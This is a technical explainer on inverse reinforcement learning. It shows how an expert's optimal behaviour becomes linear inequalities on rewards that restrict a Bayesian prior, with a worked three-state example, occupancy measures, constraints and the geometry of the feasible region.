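# Restricting a prior over rewards to those that make an expert's policy optimal

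## Inferring a reward from an expert's choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment (or to each state and action), and an algorithm looks for behaviour that accumulates as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer has the behaviour and a model of the environment, and wants to find the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take their statement of the problem from Stuart Russell, who in 1998 described the observer as having measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

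Some observers want to know the reward for its own sake. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an experimental psychologist who watches a mouse and wants to know what motivates it. An engineer building a driverless car wants the reward in order to make the car drive well. To write that reward by hand, the engineer would have to list every behaviour that matters and give each a weight, including how much worse it is to endanger a pedestrian than to run a stop sign. The engineer might instead infer those weights from recordings of human drivers, an example used in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

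To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer must assume something about how the reward produced the behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this assumption a model of behaviour. Under the strictest model, the expert is exactly optimal, so the observer rules out every reward under which some other choice would have been better.

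### An environment with three states

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps from now has weight γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

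An agent moves among three states, A, B and C. From A it can stay, go to B or go to C, and every move succeeds. Once it enters B or C, it stays there forever. At each step, the agent collects a reward that depends only on its current state. The rewards for A, B and C, in that order, form the vector r = (0, b, c). The discount factor is 0.5. An observer who knows all of this except b and c sees an expert go from A to B.

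Suppose for a moment that b = 1 and c = 0.2, so that the remaining definitions have numbers attached.

A policy gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The expert's policy is "at A, go to B". The value V of a state under a policy is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards. At B the agent collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, so V(B) = 2. At C it collects a fifth of that, so V(C) = 0.4. The expert collects nothing at A and then moves to B, whose value is discounted by half, so V(A) = 0.5 × 2 = 1.

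The action value Q is what the agent gets if it takes a given action first and follows the policy afterwards. Going to B has Q = 1, the same as V(A), because the policy goes to B from A. Going to C has Q = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Staying has Q = 0.5, since the agent loses one step and then goes to B. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which gives 0 for B, −0.5 for staying and −0.8 for C. None of these advantages is positive, as an optimal policy requires. A policy is optimal when, in every state, no action has a higher Q than the one the policy picks.

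*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines the occupancy measure as the normalised discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. Starting from A, the expert's policy puts weight 0.5 on going to B from A, weight 0.5 on being in B, and none on C. Multiplying each weight by its reward and adding up gives 0.5, which is V(A) times 1 − γ. For a fixed policy, then, value is a linear function of the reward, which is why optimality will turn into linear inequalities.

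### Many rewards explain one choice

Now the observer doesn't know the assumed numbers and sees only that the expert went to B. The table gives the action values at A under the expert's policy for seven candidate pairs (b, c).

| b | c | Q of staying | Q of going to B | Q of going to C | Is the expert's policy optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | yes |
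| 1 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | −5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | yes, tied with C |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, tied with everything |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | no, C is better |
| −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | no, staying is better |

The expert's policy is optimal under five of the seven pairs. It is also optimal under the infinitely many other pairs in which b is at least zero and at least as large as c. The optimality region is the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Many researchers, including Lazzati and Metelli, call it the feasible set.

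Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes, which differ a good deal in how much they matter. Part of it is only a choice of units. The pairs (1, 0.2) and (10, 2) describe the same preferences, just as prices in cents and in dollars describe the same shop. Adding a constant to the reward of every state changes nothing either, since the agent receives the constant whatever it does. The example has already used up that freedom by setting r(A) to 0. (Scale is harmless only while the expert's reward stands alone. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a known task reward to the person's own unknown one, and there two rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.)

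A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so no amount of observation can rule it out. Amin and Singh note that this is true even when the observer sees the expert in many different environments. Such rewards are called degenerate, and forbidding the zero vector does not eliminate them. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, but a reward that is equal for every state and action still meets both conditions.

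The remaining rewards can reflect different motives. With (1, 0.2) the expert mildly likes C, and with (1, −5) the expert strongly dislikes it, but going to B is the best choice in both cases. Watching the expert make that choice a thousand times would not distinguish the two. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that several rewards often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data. A different environment can help. If the observer blocked the way to B and the expert then went to C, (1, −5) would be ruled out.

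### Cutting off the prior

Faced with a whole region of candidates, an observer can pick one by some rule or keep a probability distribution over all of them. The Bayesian approach does the second. It needs a prior p(r), which expresses how plausible each reward seemed before the observer saw anything, and a likelihood p(O | r), the probability of the observations O if r were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution that the observer should hold afterwards:

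p(r | O) = p(O | r) p(r) / p(O)

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the prior is over the reward. Bayesian methods are also common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, but in most of the work that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) survey in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the prior is over how the environment responds to actions or over the solution itself (a value function or a policy).

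If the expert is exactly optimal, the likelihood is a hard likelihood, meaning that it is 1 when the observed policy is optimal under r and 0 when it is not. The posterior is therefore the prior set to zero outside the optimality region and rescaled to sum to one.

If the observer starts with probability 1/7 on each of the seven pairs in the table, the expert's move to B rules out two of them and leaves 1/5 on each of the others. If the observer had instead thought (1, 0.2) three times as probable as (1, −5), it would still be three times as probable after the observation. The expert's behaviour eliminates some pairs but doesn't change the relative odds of those that remain, which come from the observer's prior.

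The hard likelihood is 1 under the zero reward, even though an expert with that reward has no reason to prefer B and would go there only a third of the time if they chose among the three actions at random. This is because the likelihood indicates whether a reward is consistent with the policy, but doesn't fully describe how an indifferent expert chooses. The difference matters for a short list of candidate rewards, but not for a continuous prior over b and c, because ties occur only along the lines b = 0 and b = c, which have zero probability under a density.

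How the observer collects the expert's choices also makes no difference to the inference, as long as the records cover the same states. The observer could ask the expert what to do in each state, or follow the expert and write down the states and actions in order. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2011) showed that the likelihoods of these two records differ only by a factor that does not involve r, so the factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

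### Where the method comes from

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They saw degeneracy, the fact that many rewards fit the same policy, as a key issue. Their algorithms therefore select a reward from this set that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. When the policy is known and the environment is finite, this is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

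Ramachandran and Amir objected that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward. In their four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy. So they put a prior on rewards and computed a posterior. In their likelihood, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q value, and a parameter sets how much confidence the observer has in the expert. An occasional bad choice therefore makes a reward less probable without excluding it. They also proved that, when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under their model with a Laplacian prior.

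Qiao and Beling combined a prior with the hard likelihood. They gave the rewards a multivariate Gaussian prior and restricted it to rewards that satisfy the Ng and Russell inequalities. A plot in their paper shows the density before and after the restriction, with its peak in a different place. They used the restricted distribution mainly to find that peak, by solving a quadratic program, and did not study the distribution as a whole.

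### Why the other rewards matter

This ambiguity causes problems only when someone uses the inferred reward to act in a new situation. If the expert's situation never changed, an agent could behave optimally by copying the expert without knowing the reward, as Amin and colleagues observe of a task that repeats.

In the three-state example, the rewards (1, 0.2) and (1, −5) both fit the expert's behaviour perfectly. If the road to B is then closed, an agent that has settled on (1, 0.2) goes to C, where it expects a small positive return. If the true reward is (1, −5), the agent gets −5, whereas staying at A would have returned 0.

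Inferring a reward from an expert's choices is connected to aligning an AI system with a person's aims. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formalises alignment as a game between a human and a robot in which both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first. Such a robot will meet situations in which nobody has shown it what to do. Amin and colleagues give the example of a car that is rewarded for parallel parking and parks successfully but boxes in the neighbouring cars, because the task reward left out the courtesy that a human driver brings to every task.

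Formal results suggest that the three-state case is not an isolated one. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed in general to have the same optimal policies as the true reward if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, though changing the starting state is safe. A lemma in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that for any reward there is another that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but may take any value on the state–action pairs where the new environment's transitions differ. This is a worst case, and a sensible prior may make such rewards improbable. But an observer who keeps only one reward cannot tell how much depended on that choice, whereas one who keeps the restricted distribution can at least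 see that c might be 0.2 or −5.

An observer who takes this approach first writes the expert's optimality as a list of linear inequalities on the rewards. Rewards can grow without limit and still satisfy these inequalities, so the observer then bounds the region and places a prior over it. The next step is to compute the peak or average of the restricted distribution, or to draw samples from it. Real cases require changes to this method, because the observer may have seen only some of the states, may know the environment only roughly, or may be watching an expert who makes mistakes. Finally, the observer must choose which policy to follow while many rewards are still possible.

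## Writing the expert's optimality as linear inequalities

To establish that the expert's policy is optimal, the observer only has to check, in each state, that the expert would not have gained by changing one action. Each check is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. This avoids comparing the policy with every other policy. An agent with five actions in each of 256 states has 5^256 deterministic policies, roughly 10^179.

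For now, we assume the observer knows the environment and the single action the expert takes in every state. Incomplete knowledge of either needs separate treatment later.

### The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward

Put the states in some order and write their rewards as a vector r. Let P_π be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of each next state when the agent follows the expert's policy π. The value of a state is the reward collected there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

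V = r + γP_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) r

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. If I − γP_π had no inverse, some non-zero vector x would satisfy x = γP_π x. But each entry of P_π x is a weighted average of the entries of x, so the largest absolute value among the entries of x would be at most γ times itself, which is impossible because x is non-zero.

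The inverse also has a concrete meaning. It equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + ..., so its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of times that an agent starting in s can expect to be in s′. In the three-state example, with the states in the order A, B, C, the two matrices are:

```
P_π  =  0  1  0        (I − 0.5 P_π)^(-1)  =  1  1  0
        0  1  0                               0  2  0
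        0  0  1                               0  0  2
```

The top row on the right shows one visit to A, then a discounted total of one visit to B, and none to C. So V(A) = r(A) + r(B), V(B) = 2r(B) and V(C) = 2r(C). For the rewards (0, 1, 0.2) these equal 1, 2 and 0.4, as before.

This works only because the policy is fixed. The value of the best policy is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each policy, so its slope can change where the best policy changes. At A, with r(A) = 0, this value is the largest of 0, b and c. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the optimal value is convex in the reward and differentiable almost everywhere. An observer can avoid the maximum over policies by comparing the expert's actions using the values of the expert's own policy.

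### Why single changes are enough

A short proof shows that if no change to a policy in a single state improves it, then changing it in several states at once doesn't improve it either.

Take any other policy, with value V′, transition matrix P′ and immediate rewards r′ (the same as r if rewards depend only on the state). For each state s, let g(s) be the advantage, under the expert's policy, of the action that the other policy takes there. In matrix form, g = r′ + γP′V − V. Since V′ = r′ + γP′V′, subtracting V from both sides gives

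V′ − V = g + γP′(V′ − V), and therefore V′ − V = (I − γP′)^(-1) g

The entries of the inverse are expected visit counts, so none are negative. Therefore, if no action has a positive advantage, no entry of g is positive and V′ is no larger than V in any state.

For the converse, suppose some action has a positive advantage in state s. Let the other policy take that action in s and copy the expert everywhere else. Then g is positive at s and zero elsewhere. An agent starting in s visits it at least once, so V′(s) exceeds V(s) by at least g(s), and the expert's policy is not optimal. A policy is therefore optimal in every state exactly when none of its advantages is positive.

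With the rewards (0, 1, 0.2), staying at A for one step and then going to B lowers the agent's return by 0.5. An agent that stays forever loses this 0.5 once per discounted visit to A. Its discounted visits total 2, so it loses 2 × 0.5 = 1, and its value falls from 1 to 0. A policy that randomises does no better, because its g(s) is an average of advantages.

### When rewards depend only on the state

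Let P_a be the transition matrix of an agent that takes action a in every state. The values of taking a once are Q_a = r + γP_a V, while the expert gets V = r + γP_π V. The agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does next, so r cancels from the comparison. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, takes the same step. What remains is P_π V ≥ P_a V, and substituting the formula for V gives

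(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) r ≥ 0 for every action a

The inequality holds entry by entry, with one entry for each state. Ng and Russell published this condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

In the three-state example, every action taken in B or C leaves the agent where it is, so only the rows for A matter. For staying, the row of P_π − P_a is (−1, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the inverse gives (−1, 1, 0) again. For going to C, the row is (0, 1, −1), and the product is (0, 2, −2). The expert's move to B therefore shows that

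r(B) ≥ r(A) and r(B) ≥ r(C)

Setting r(A) = 0 turns these into b ≥ 0 and b ≥ c, the conditions that separated the candidates in the earlier table.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) applied these inequalities to a 16-by-16 grid in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and 10% of the time it moved at random. Among the rewards that satisfied the inequalities, they looked for a sparse one that clearly separated the expert's actions from the alternatives. The computation took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and a random reward would score about 0.

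They also computed an optimal policy from the recovered reward, and it agreed with the expert's in 94% of the cells. Ties probably explain the other 6%. The inequalities guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal under any reward that satisfies them, but they allow another action to be exactly as good as the expert's, and a solver may return either one.

### When actions carry rewards of their own

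Many tasks have actions that cost something in themselves, such as fuel or a toll. The immediate rewards then differ between actions and no longer cancel. The unknown becomes a longer vector R with an entry for each state and action, and Choi and Kim write the condition as

[I − (I_A − γT)(I − γT_π)^(-1) E_π] R ≤ 0

This is easiest to read from right to left. E_π picks out the rewards of the expert's own actions. Multiplying by (I − γT_π)^(-1), where T_π is the matrix called P_π above, turns them into V. The matrix I_A copies each state's value once for every action, and T holds the transition probabilities of every state–action pair, so (I_A − γT)V is the value of the current state minus the discounted expected value of the next one. Subtracting that from R leaves Q − V. The whole bracket therefore converts rewards into advantages, and the condition is that no advantage is positive.

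Suppose that leaving A in the three-state example carries a penalty m, while staying carries none. Then V(A) = b − m. Staying for one step and then leaving is worth half of that, so leaving at once is at least as good only if b ≥ m. Going to C carries the same penalty as going to B, so the condition b ≥ c doesn't change. An observer who knew m would learn more from the expert's move than before, because the expert accepted the penalty to get to B. An observer who didn't know m would have three unknowns but still only two inequalities.

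Choi and Kim call the set of solutions the reward optimality region, and they use it to avoid solving the environment for every candidate reward. Their algorithm multiplies each new candidate by the matrices it has already computed. If one of the products has no positive entry, the corresponding policy is optimal for the new reward too.

### When a few features determine the reward

In a large environment, a separate unknown for every state is often more freedom than the observer wants. The observer can instead describe each state by a short list of features φ(s), such as the colour of a cell or the distance to a kerb, and assume that r(s) = w·φ(s) for some unknown weights w. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define μ(s, a) as the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after taking a in s and then following the policy. The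 action value is then w·μ(s, a), and the expert's choice of a over an alternative a′ gives

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Each inequality confines w to a half-space, meaning one side of a plane through the origin. There is now one unknown per feature, however many states there are. For continuous environments, Brown and Niekum suggest approximating the region from a representative sample of states. If the true reward depends on something the features leave out, the region cannot contain that reward.

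Their worked example is a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell ends the task, the cell to its right is grey, and the rest are white. The discount factor is 0.9, and the unknowns are the weight w0 of a white cell and w1 of a grey one. From the top right corner, the expert could reach the end in two moves by crossing the grey cell, but it takes the four-move route along the bottom row. After the common terms cancel, preferring this detour requires (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³)w0 ≥ w1, or 2.539w0 ≥ w1.

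The only other condition that matters is w0 ≤ 0, because an agent rewarded for stepping on white cells would never end the task. So each step on white is penalized, and a step on grey is penalized at least 2.539 times as much. This ratio depends on the discount factor, which dropped out of the three-state example.

### Experts who randomise

So far the expert has taken one action in each state. If it sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, both must be optimal. This gives an inequality in each direction, so the two actions must have equal value. For example, if the expert sometimes goes to B and sometimes to C, then r(B) = r(C). The region then shrinks from a wedge of the (b, c) plane to a half-line, which has no area.

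This can cause an algorithm that measures uncertainty by volume to underestimate it. Brown and Niekum examined Cakmak and Lopes's earlier method for choosing the demonstrations that teach a reward most efficiently. The method adds demonstrations until the region of rewards consistent with them is small, and it estimates the region's volume by sampling random points. If the demonstrations include two equally good actions from the same state, the volume drops to zero and the method stops, even if it has learned nothing about the other rewards.

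On random grids of 81 cells, the method using ten million random points to estimate volume chose about 8 state–action pairs, and a learner trained on them acted wrongly in 19% of states. Brown and Niekum's own method works with the list of half-spaces and ignores volume. It chose about 17 pairs, and the learner acted wrongly in 0.7% of states. Ties and sampling error in the volume estimates both contributed to the difference.

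### The same condition in terms of occupancy

An observer may know how often the expert visits each state and action without having a policy written out as a table. Since a policy's value at the start is proportional to r·d, where d is its occupancy measure, an expert with occupancy measure d_E does as well as possible from the start exactly when

r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for every achievable occupancy measure d

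A vector d is achievable if it has no negative entries and the weight on each state equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there plus γ times the weight that arrives from all states, including that one. These conditions are linear, so the achievable vectors form a polytope, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent starts at A and we count only the time it spends in each state. Going to B gives the occupancy (0.5, 0.5, 0), staying gives (1, 0, 0) and going to C gives (0.5, 0, 0.5). The polytope is the triangle with these corners. Comparing the expert's corner, (0.5, 0.5, 0), with the other two gives 0.5r(B) − 0.5r(A) ≥ 0 and 0.5r(B) − 0.5r(C) ≥ 0, the same inequalities as before.

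A reward vector is a direction in this picture, and an agent maximises the reward by choosing the point of the triangle farthest in that direction. The optimality region is the set of directions for which the expert's corner is the farthest point. This set is called the normal cone at d_E. The cone is wide at a sharp corner and thin in the middle of an edge, where the expert mixes two policies. The thin cone is the geometric version of the tie between B and C.

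Checking all the corners would mean going through all the deterministic policies again. Kim and colleagues avoid this with linear-programming duality. A reward r makes d_E optimal exactly when there is some vector v, with one entry for each state, such that

(1 − γ)μ0·v = r·d_E, and v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state) for every s and a

where μ0 holds the probabilities of starting in each state. Any v that satisfies the inequalities is at least as large as the value of every policy, because no action can beat it for even one step. The equation adds that the expert's return reaches this upper limit, so no other policy can do better. Both conditions are linear in r and v taken together. The observer pays with extra unknowns but does not have to invert a matrix.

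In the three-state example, the equation gives v(A) = r(A) + r(B). The inequality for staying at A is v(A) ≥ r(A) + 0.5v(A), which simplifies to r(B) ≥ r(A). The inequality for staying at C gives v(C) ≥ 2r(C), so the inequality for going to C implies r(B) ≥ r(C).

The observer can also work backwards to construct every reward in the region. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a decomposition of the normal cone that gives a method for the case where the expert simply maximises reward. The observer chooses any number v(s) for each state s, gives each action the expert uses there a reward of v(s) minus the discounted expected v of the next state, and gives every other action that amount or less. For example, starting from v = (1, 2, 0.4) and lowering the reward for staying by 0.5 and the reward for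 going to C by 0.8 gives back the rewards (0, 1, 0.2). The freedom to choose v is known as potential shaping, and it affects the shape of the region.

### States that the expert never reaches

The matrix conditions require the policy to be optimal in every state, while the occupancy condition requires it to be optimal only from the start. The two agree if the expert visits every state with positive probability, as it does when it might start in any of them. Otherwise the occupancy condition is weaker. For instance, if the expert starts at B, it never leaves, and its occupancy is compatible with any rewards.

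The difference matters most when someone fills in the missing part of a policy. Suppose C now has an exit to B. The expert starts at A and goes to B, so it never faces the choice at C. Its behaviour still shows that r(B) ≥ r(A) and r(B) ≥ r(C).

Suppose the observer needs a complete policy for the matrix formula and writes down "at C, stay". This is optimal only if staying at C, worth 2r(C), is at least as good as leaving for B, worth r(C) + r(B), which requires r(C) ≥ r(B). Together with the genuine inequality, this forces r(B) = r(C), so a choice the expert never made eliminates almost the whole region. Writing "at C, leave" happens to do no harm, but an observer who doesn't know the rewards can't tell which entry is safe.

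Software may fill in a policy's entries for unvisited states by default. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a standard formula for converting an occupancy measure into a policy, which gives every action equal probability in a state that the agent never visits. They note that this choice is arbitrary. An observer who treated it as evidence would conclude that all the actions in that state are equally good. An observer with records from a fixed starting point should therefore use the occupancy condition. The matrix formulas are appropriate when the expert has revealed what it would do in every state.

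### Counting the inequalities and removing the redundant ones

Each state contributes one inequality for each action the expert did not choose, so S states and A actions give S(A − 1) inequalities. The table gives the sizes for a grid with 256 states and five actions, like that of Zhu and colleagues.

| Form | Unknowns | Conditions | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rewards | S | S(A − 1) | 256 unknowns, 1,024 inequalities |
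| State–action rewards | SA | S(A − 1) | 1,280 unknowns, 1,024 inequalities |
| k features | k | S(A − 1) | k unknowns, 1,024 inequalities |
| Occupancy, corner by corner | SA | up to A^S − 1 | 1,280 unknowns, about 10^179 inequalities |
| Occupancy with v | SA + S | SA, plus one equation | 1,536 unknowns, 1,280 inequalities |

Zhu and colleagues count 2SA inequalities for their own program, or 2,560 on this grid. Besides the optimality conditions, these include upper and lower limits on each reward and conditions used in their search for a well-separated reward.

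Many of these inequalities are redundant. Brown and Niekum's grid of six cells has four actions, so the formula gives 18 inequalities, but two were enough to describe the region. Some inequalities are trivially true because two actions lead to the same place. In the three-state example, the formula gives six, and the four from B and C are 0 ≥ 0. Others follow from a combination of the rest, as when an action leads at random to one of several outcomes that the expert could have chosen directly but didn't. Suppose the agent at A had a fourth action that left it there or sent it to C with equal probability. The inequality for this action is 1.5r(B) ≥ 0.5r(A) + r(C), which is the sum of r(B) ≥ r(C) and half of r(B) ≥ r(A).

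A linear program can find all the redundant inequalities. To test h·r ≥ 0, where h is one row of the matrix, the observer deletes that inequality and minimizes h·r subject to the others. If the minimum is 0, the others imply the deleted inequality and it can stay out; otherwise it goes back in. Because h·r could fall without limit when the inequality is needed, it helps to add the condition h·r ≥ −1, so that the solver returns either 0 or −1.

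Brown and Niekum scale the rows to the same length, discard duplicates and rows of zeros, and then go through the list once in this way. They delete each redundant inequality before testing the next. If two copies of the same inequality were both tested before either was deleted, each would make the other redundant, and deleting both would lose a real boundary.

Redundant inequalities do not change the region, so an observer who only wants to test a few candidate rewards can leave them in. Removing them helps when a program has to check the boundaries thousands of times, or when someone wants to know which of the expert's choices were informative. In Brown and Niekum's experiment, the policies covered 81 cells, but about 17 state–action pairs, covering about a fifth of the cells, were enough to determine the region.

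### Experts who have to follow rules

All of these inequalities assume that the expert was free to take the alternatives. A driver who keeps to 50 kilometres an hour may only be obeying a speed limit, and an expert who stays away from C may be under orders. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour model such rules as limits on expected discounted costs. Each rule adds a linear constraint on the occupancy measure, which cuts off part of the polytope. The expert only has to be optimal among the occupancies that remain. Removing alternatives can only remove inequalities, so for the same behaviour the set of possible rewards stays the same or grows.

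If a rule forbids the expert from entering C, its move to B shows only that r(B) ≥ r(A), and r(C) could be anything. The pair b = 1 and c = 2, which the earlier table excluded, is possible again.

Suppose a partial limit lets the expert go to C with probability at most 0.2, and the expert goes to C with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8. Without the limit, this mixture would be optimal only if r(B) = r(C). With the limit, it is optimal for any rewards with r(C) ≥ r(B) ≥ r(A), because an expert who prefers C goes there as often as allowed and otherwise takes the next best option. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, a limit adds a new direction to the normal cone exactly when the expert has reached it. Here, that direction is a higher reward for C.

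An observer who doesn't know about the limit may therefore infer a region that leaves out the true reward. If b = 1 and c = 2, the observer of this expert concludes that b = c. Subtracting 1 from the true reward at C gives a reward that fits this conclusion, and that 1 is the Lagrange multiplier on the limit. The reduced reward explains the expert's behaviour only while the limit applies. Without the limit, the expert goes to C every time, while an agent with the reduced reward is indifferent between B and C.

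Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a similar example with one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. Their expert also gets a bonus for randomness, so it would take the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint caps this at 75%. An observer who ignores the constraint infers that the rewards differ by about 1.1. An observer who knows about it can conclude only that they differ by at least that much, which is less precise but consistent with the true difference of 2.

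## The shape of the region and how to bound it

Each optimality condition requires some weighted sum of the rewards to be at least zero. If two reward vectors satisfy all of these conditions, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The optimality region is therefore a convex cone.

In the three-state example, the cone is a wedge in the plane of b and c. One edge runs straight down from the origin, where b = 0 and c is negative. The other runs up and to the right, where b = c. The angle between them is 90 + 45 = 135 degrees. In this drawing, # marks the pairs under which going to B is optimal:

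```
   c
   1     .     .     .     .     #
  0.5    .     .     .     #     #
   0     .     .     #     #     #
 -0.5    .     .     #     #     #
  -1     .     .     #     #     #
        -1   -0.5    0    0.5    1    b
```

The wedge extends forever downward and to the right. Within the box from −1 to 1, it is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Its area is 1.5 out of the box's 4, or 3/8. The wedge's 135-degree angle is also 3/8 of a full turn, and the two fractions match because both edges happen to lie on lines of symmetry of the square.

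If the expert must be exactly optimal, multiplying a possible reward by a positive constant gives another possible reward. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) instead allows the expert's return to fall short of the best by up to ε. The set of possible rewards is still convex, but it is generally not a cone, since doubling a reward also doubles the shortfall, which can then exceed ε.

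The cone always contains the constant rewards, including zero, because they make every policy optimal. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sorts problems with state rewards into three regimes. In the first, only the zero reward makes the expert's policy optimal. This regime cannot occur, because each row of P_π − P_a sums to zero and a constant reward therefore meets every inequality with equality. The useful part of the classification is whether some reward makes the expert's policy strictly better than the alternatives.

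Sometimes only constant rewards make the expert's policy optimal. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two states, where the agent can stay or switch and the expert always switches. If one state had a higher reward, the expert would do better to stay there, so the two rewards must be equal.

Requiring the reward to be a combination of given features can rule out even the nonzero constant rewards. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, give a condition under which only the zero reward remains. Suppose the reward in the three-state example is w times a single feature that equals 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C. Preferring B to A requires w ≥ 0 and preferring B to C requires w ≤ 0, so w = 0. Such a result is a reason to doubt the features or the assumption that the expert is optimal.

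### Values and advantages as coordinates

A deterministic expert's region never collapses in this way if every state–action pair has a reward of its own. A change of coordinates shows why. Writing out Q(s,a) in A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s'|s,a) V(s') + A(s,a)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. For the expert's own action, A(s,a) = 0.

As in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's construction, the observer can also choose V and A first and compute the reward from them, though here A may be positive too. On the expert's actions, the formula becomes V = r_π + γP_π V, where r_π holds the rewards of those actions. This equation has only one solution, so V and A are the expert's value function and advantages under that reward. Every reward therefore corresponds to exactly one choice of V and A.

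In these coordinates the expert is optimal exactly when no advantage A is positive. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknown rewards. They become 10 values, which can be anything, and 30 advantages, which must be zero or less. Each of the 30 inequalities restricts a different coordinate, so none is redundant, and the region has the full 40 dimensions.

State rewards are the special case in which all actions in a state share one reward. They form a subspace of the larger space, and this subspace may touch the cone only at its boundary. For the expert who always switches, the advantage of staying in one state is γ times the difference between the two states' values, and the advantage of staying in the other is the negative of that, so both can be non-positive only if both are zero.

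In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), Poiani, Curti and colleagues credit this description of the region to 2021 work by Metelli and colleagues. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts it to tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, with separate values and advantages for each step. Its printed formula has a plus sign before the next state's value, but the definition of Q requires a minus.

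### How the change of coordinates affects volume

A uniform distribution over rewards assigns probability in proportion to volume, so the observer needs to know how volume changes between the two descriptions. List the rewards of the expert's S actions first and the others after them. The matrix that turns (V, A) into r then has four blocks:

```
                          V              A
expert's actions      I − γP_π           0
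other actions         E − γP             I
```

Here E copies each state's value to the other actions available there, and P holds the transition probabilities of those actions. The top right block is zero because the advantages of the expert's own actions are fixed at zero. The determinant of a block triangular matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks, so the volume factor is |det(I − γP_π)|. Lazzati and Metelli reach the same result by expanding the determinant one column at a time.

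When every move succeeds, the factor is a product over the loops in which the policy can end up, where a loop of n states contributes 1 − γ^n. In the three-state example, if the expert goes to B, there are two loops, one at B and one at C, so the factor is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the expert stays at A, there is a third loop, and the factor falls to 0.125.

Lazzati and Metelli show that, in general, the factor lies between (1 − γ)^S and (1 + γ)^S. The upper limit can be lowered to 1 because the logarithm of det(I − γP_π) is never positive. This logarithm equals minus the sum of γ^k tr(P_π^k)/k over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Those entries are probabilities, so no term of the sum is negative.

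Once the observer has seen the expert's whole policy, the factor is a constant and cancels when the distribution is rescaled to total probability 1. A distribution that is uniform over some part of the region in (V, A) is therefore also uniform over the corresponding rewards. The factor matters when the observer compares the regions of different policies, for example to work out how probable a policy was before anyone saw it. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, the factor is 1, because the value at each step depends only on later steps and the matrix can therefore be arranged in triangular form with ones on the diagonal.

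### What behaviour in one environment cannot reveal

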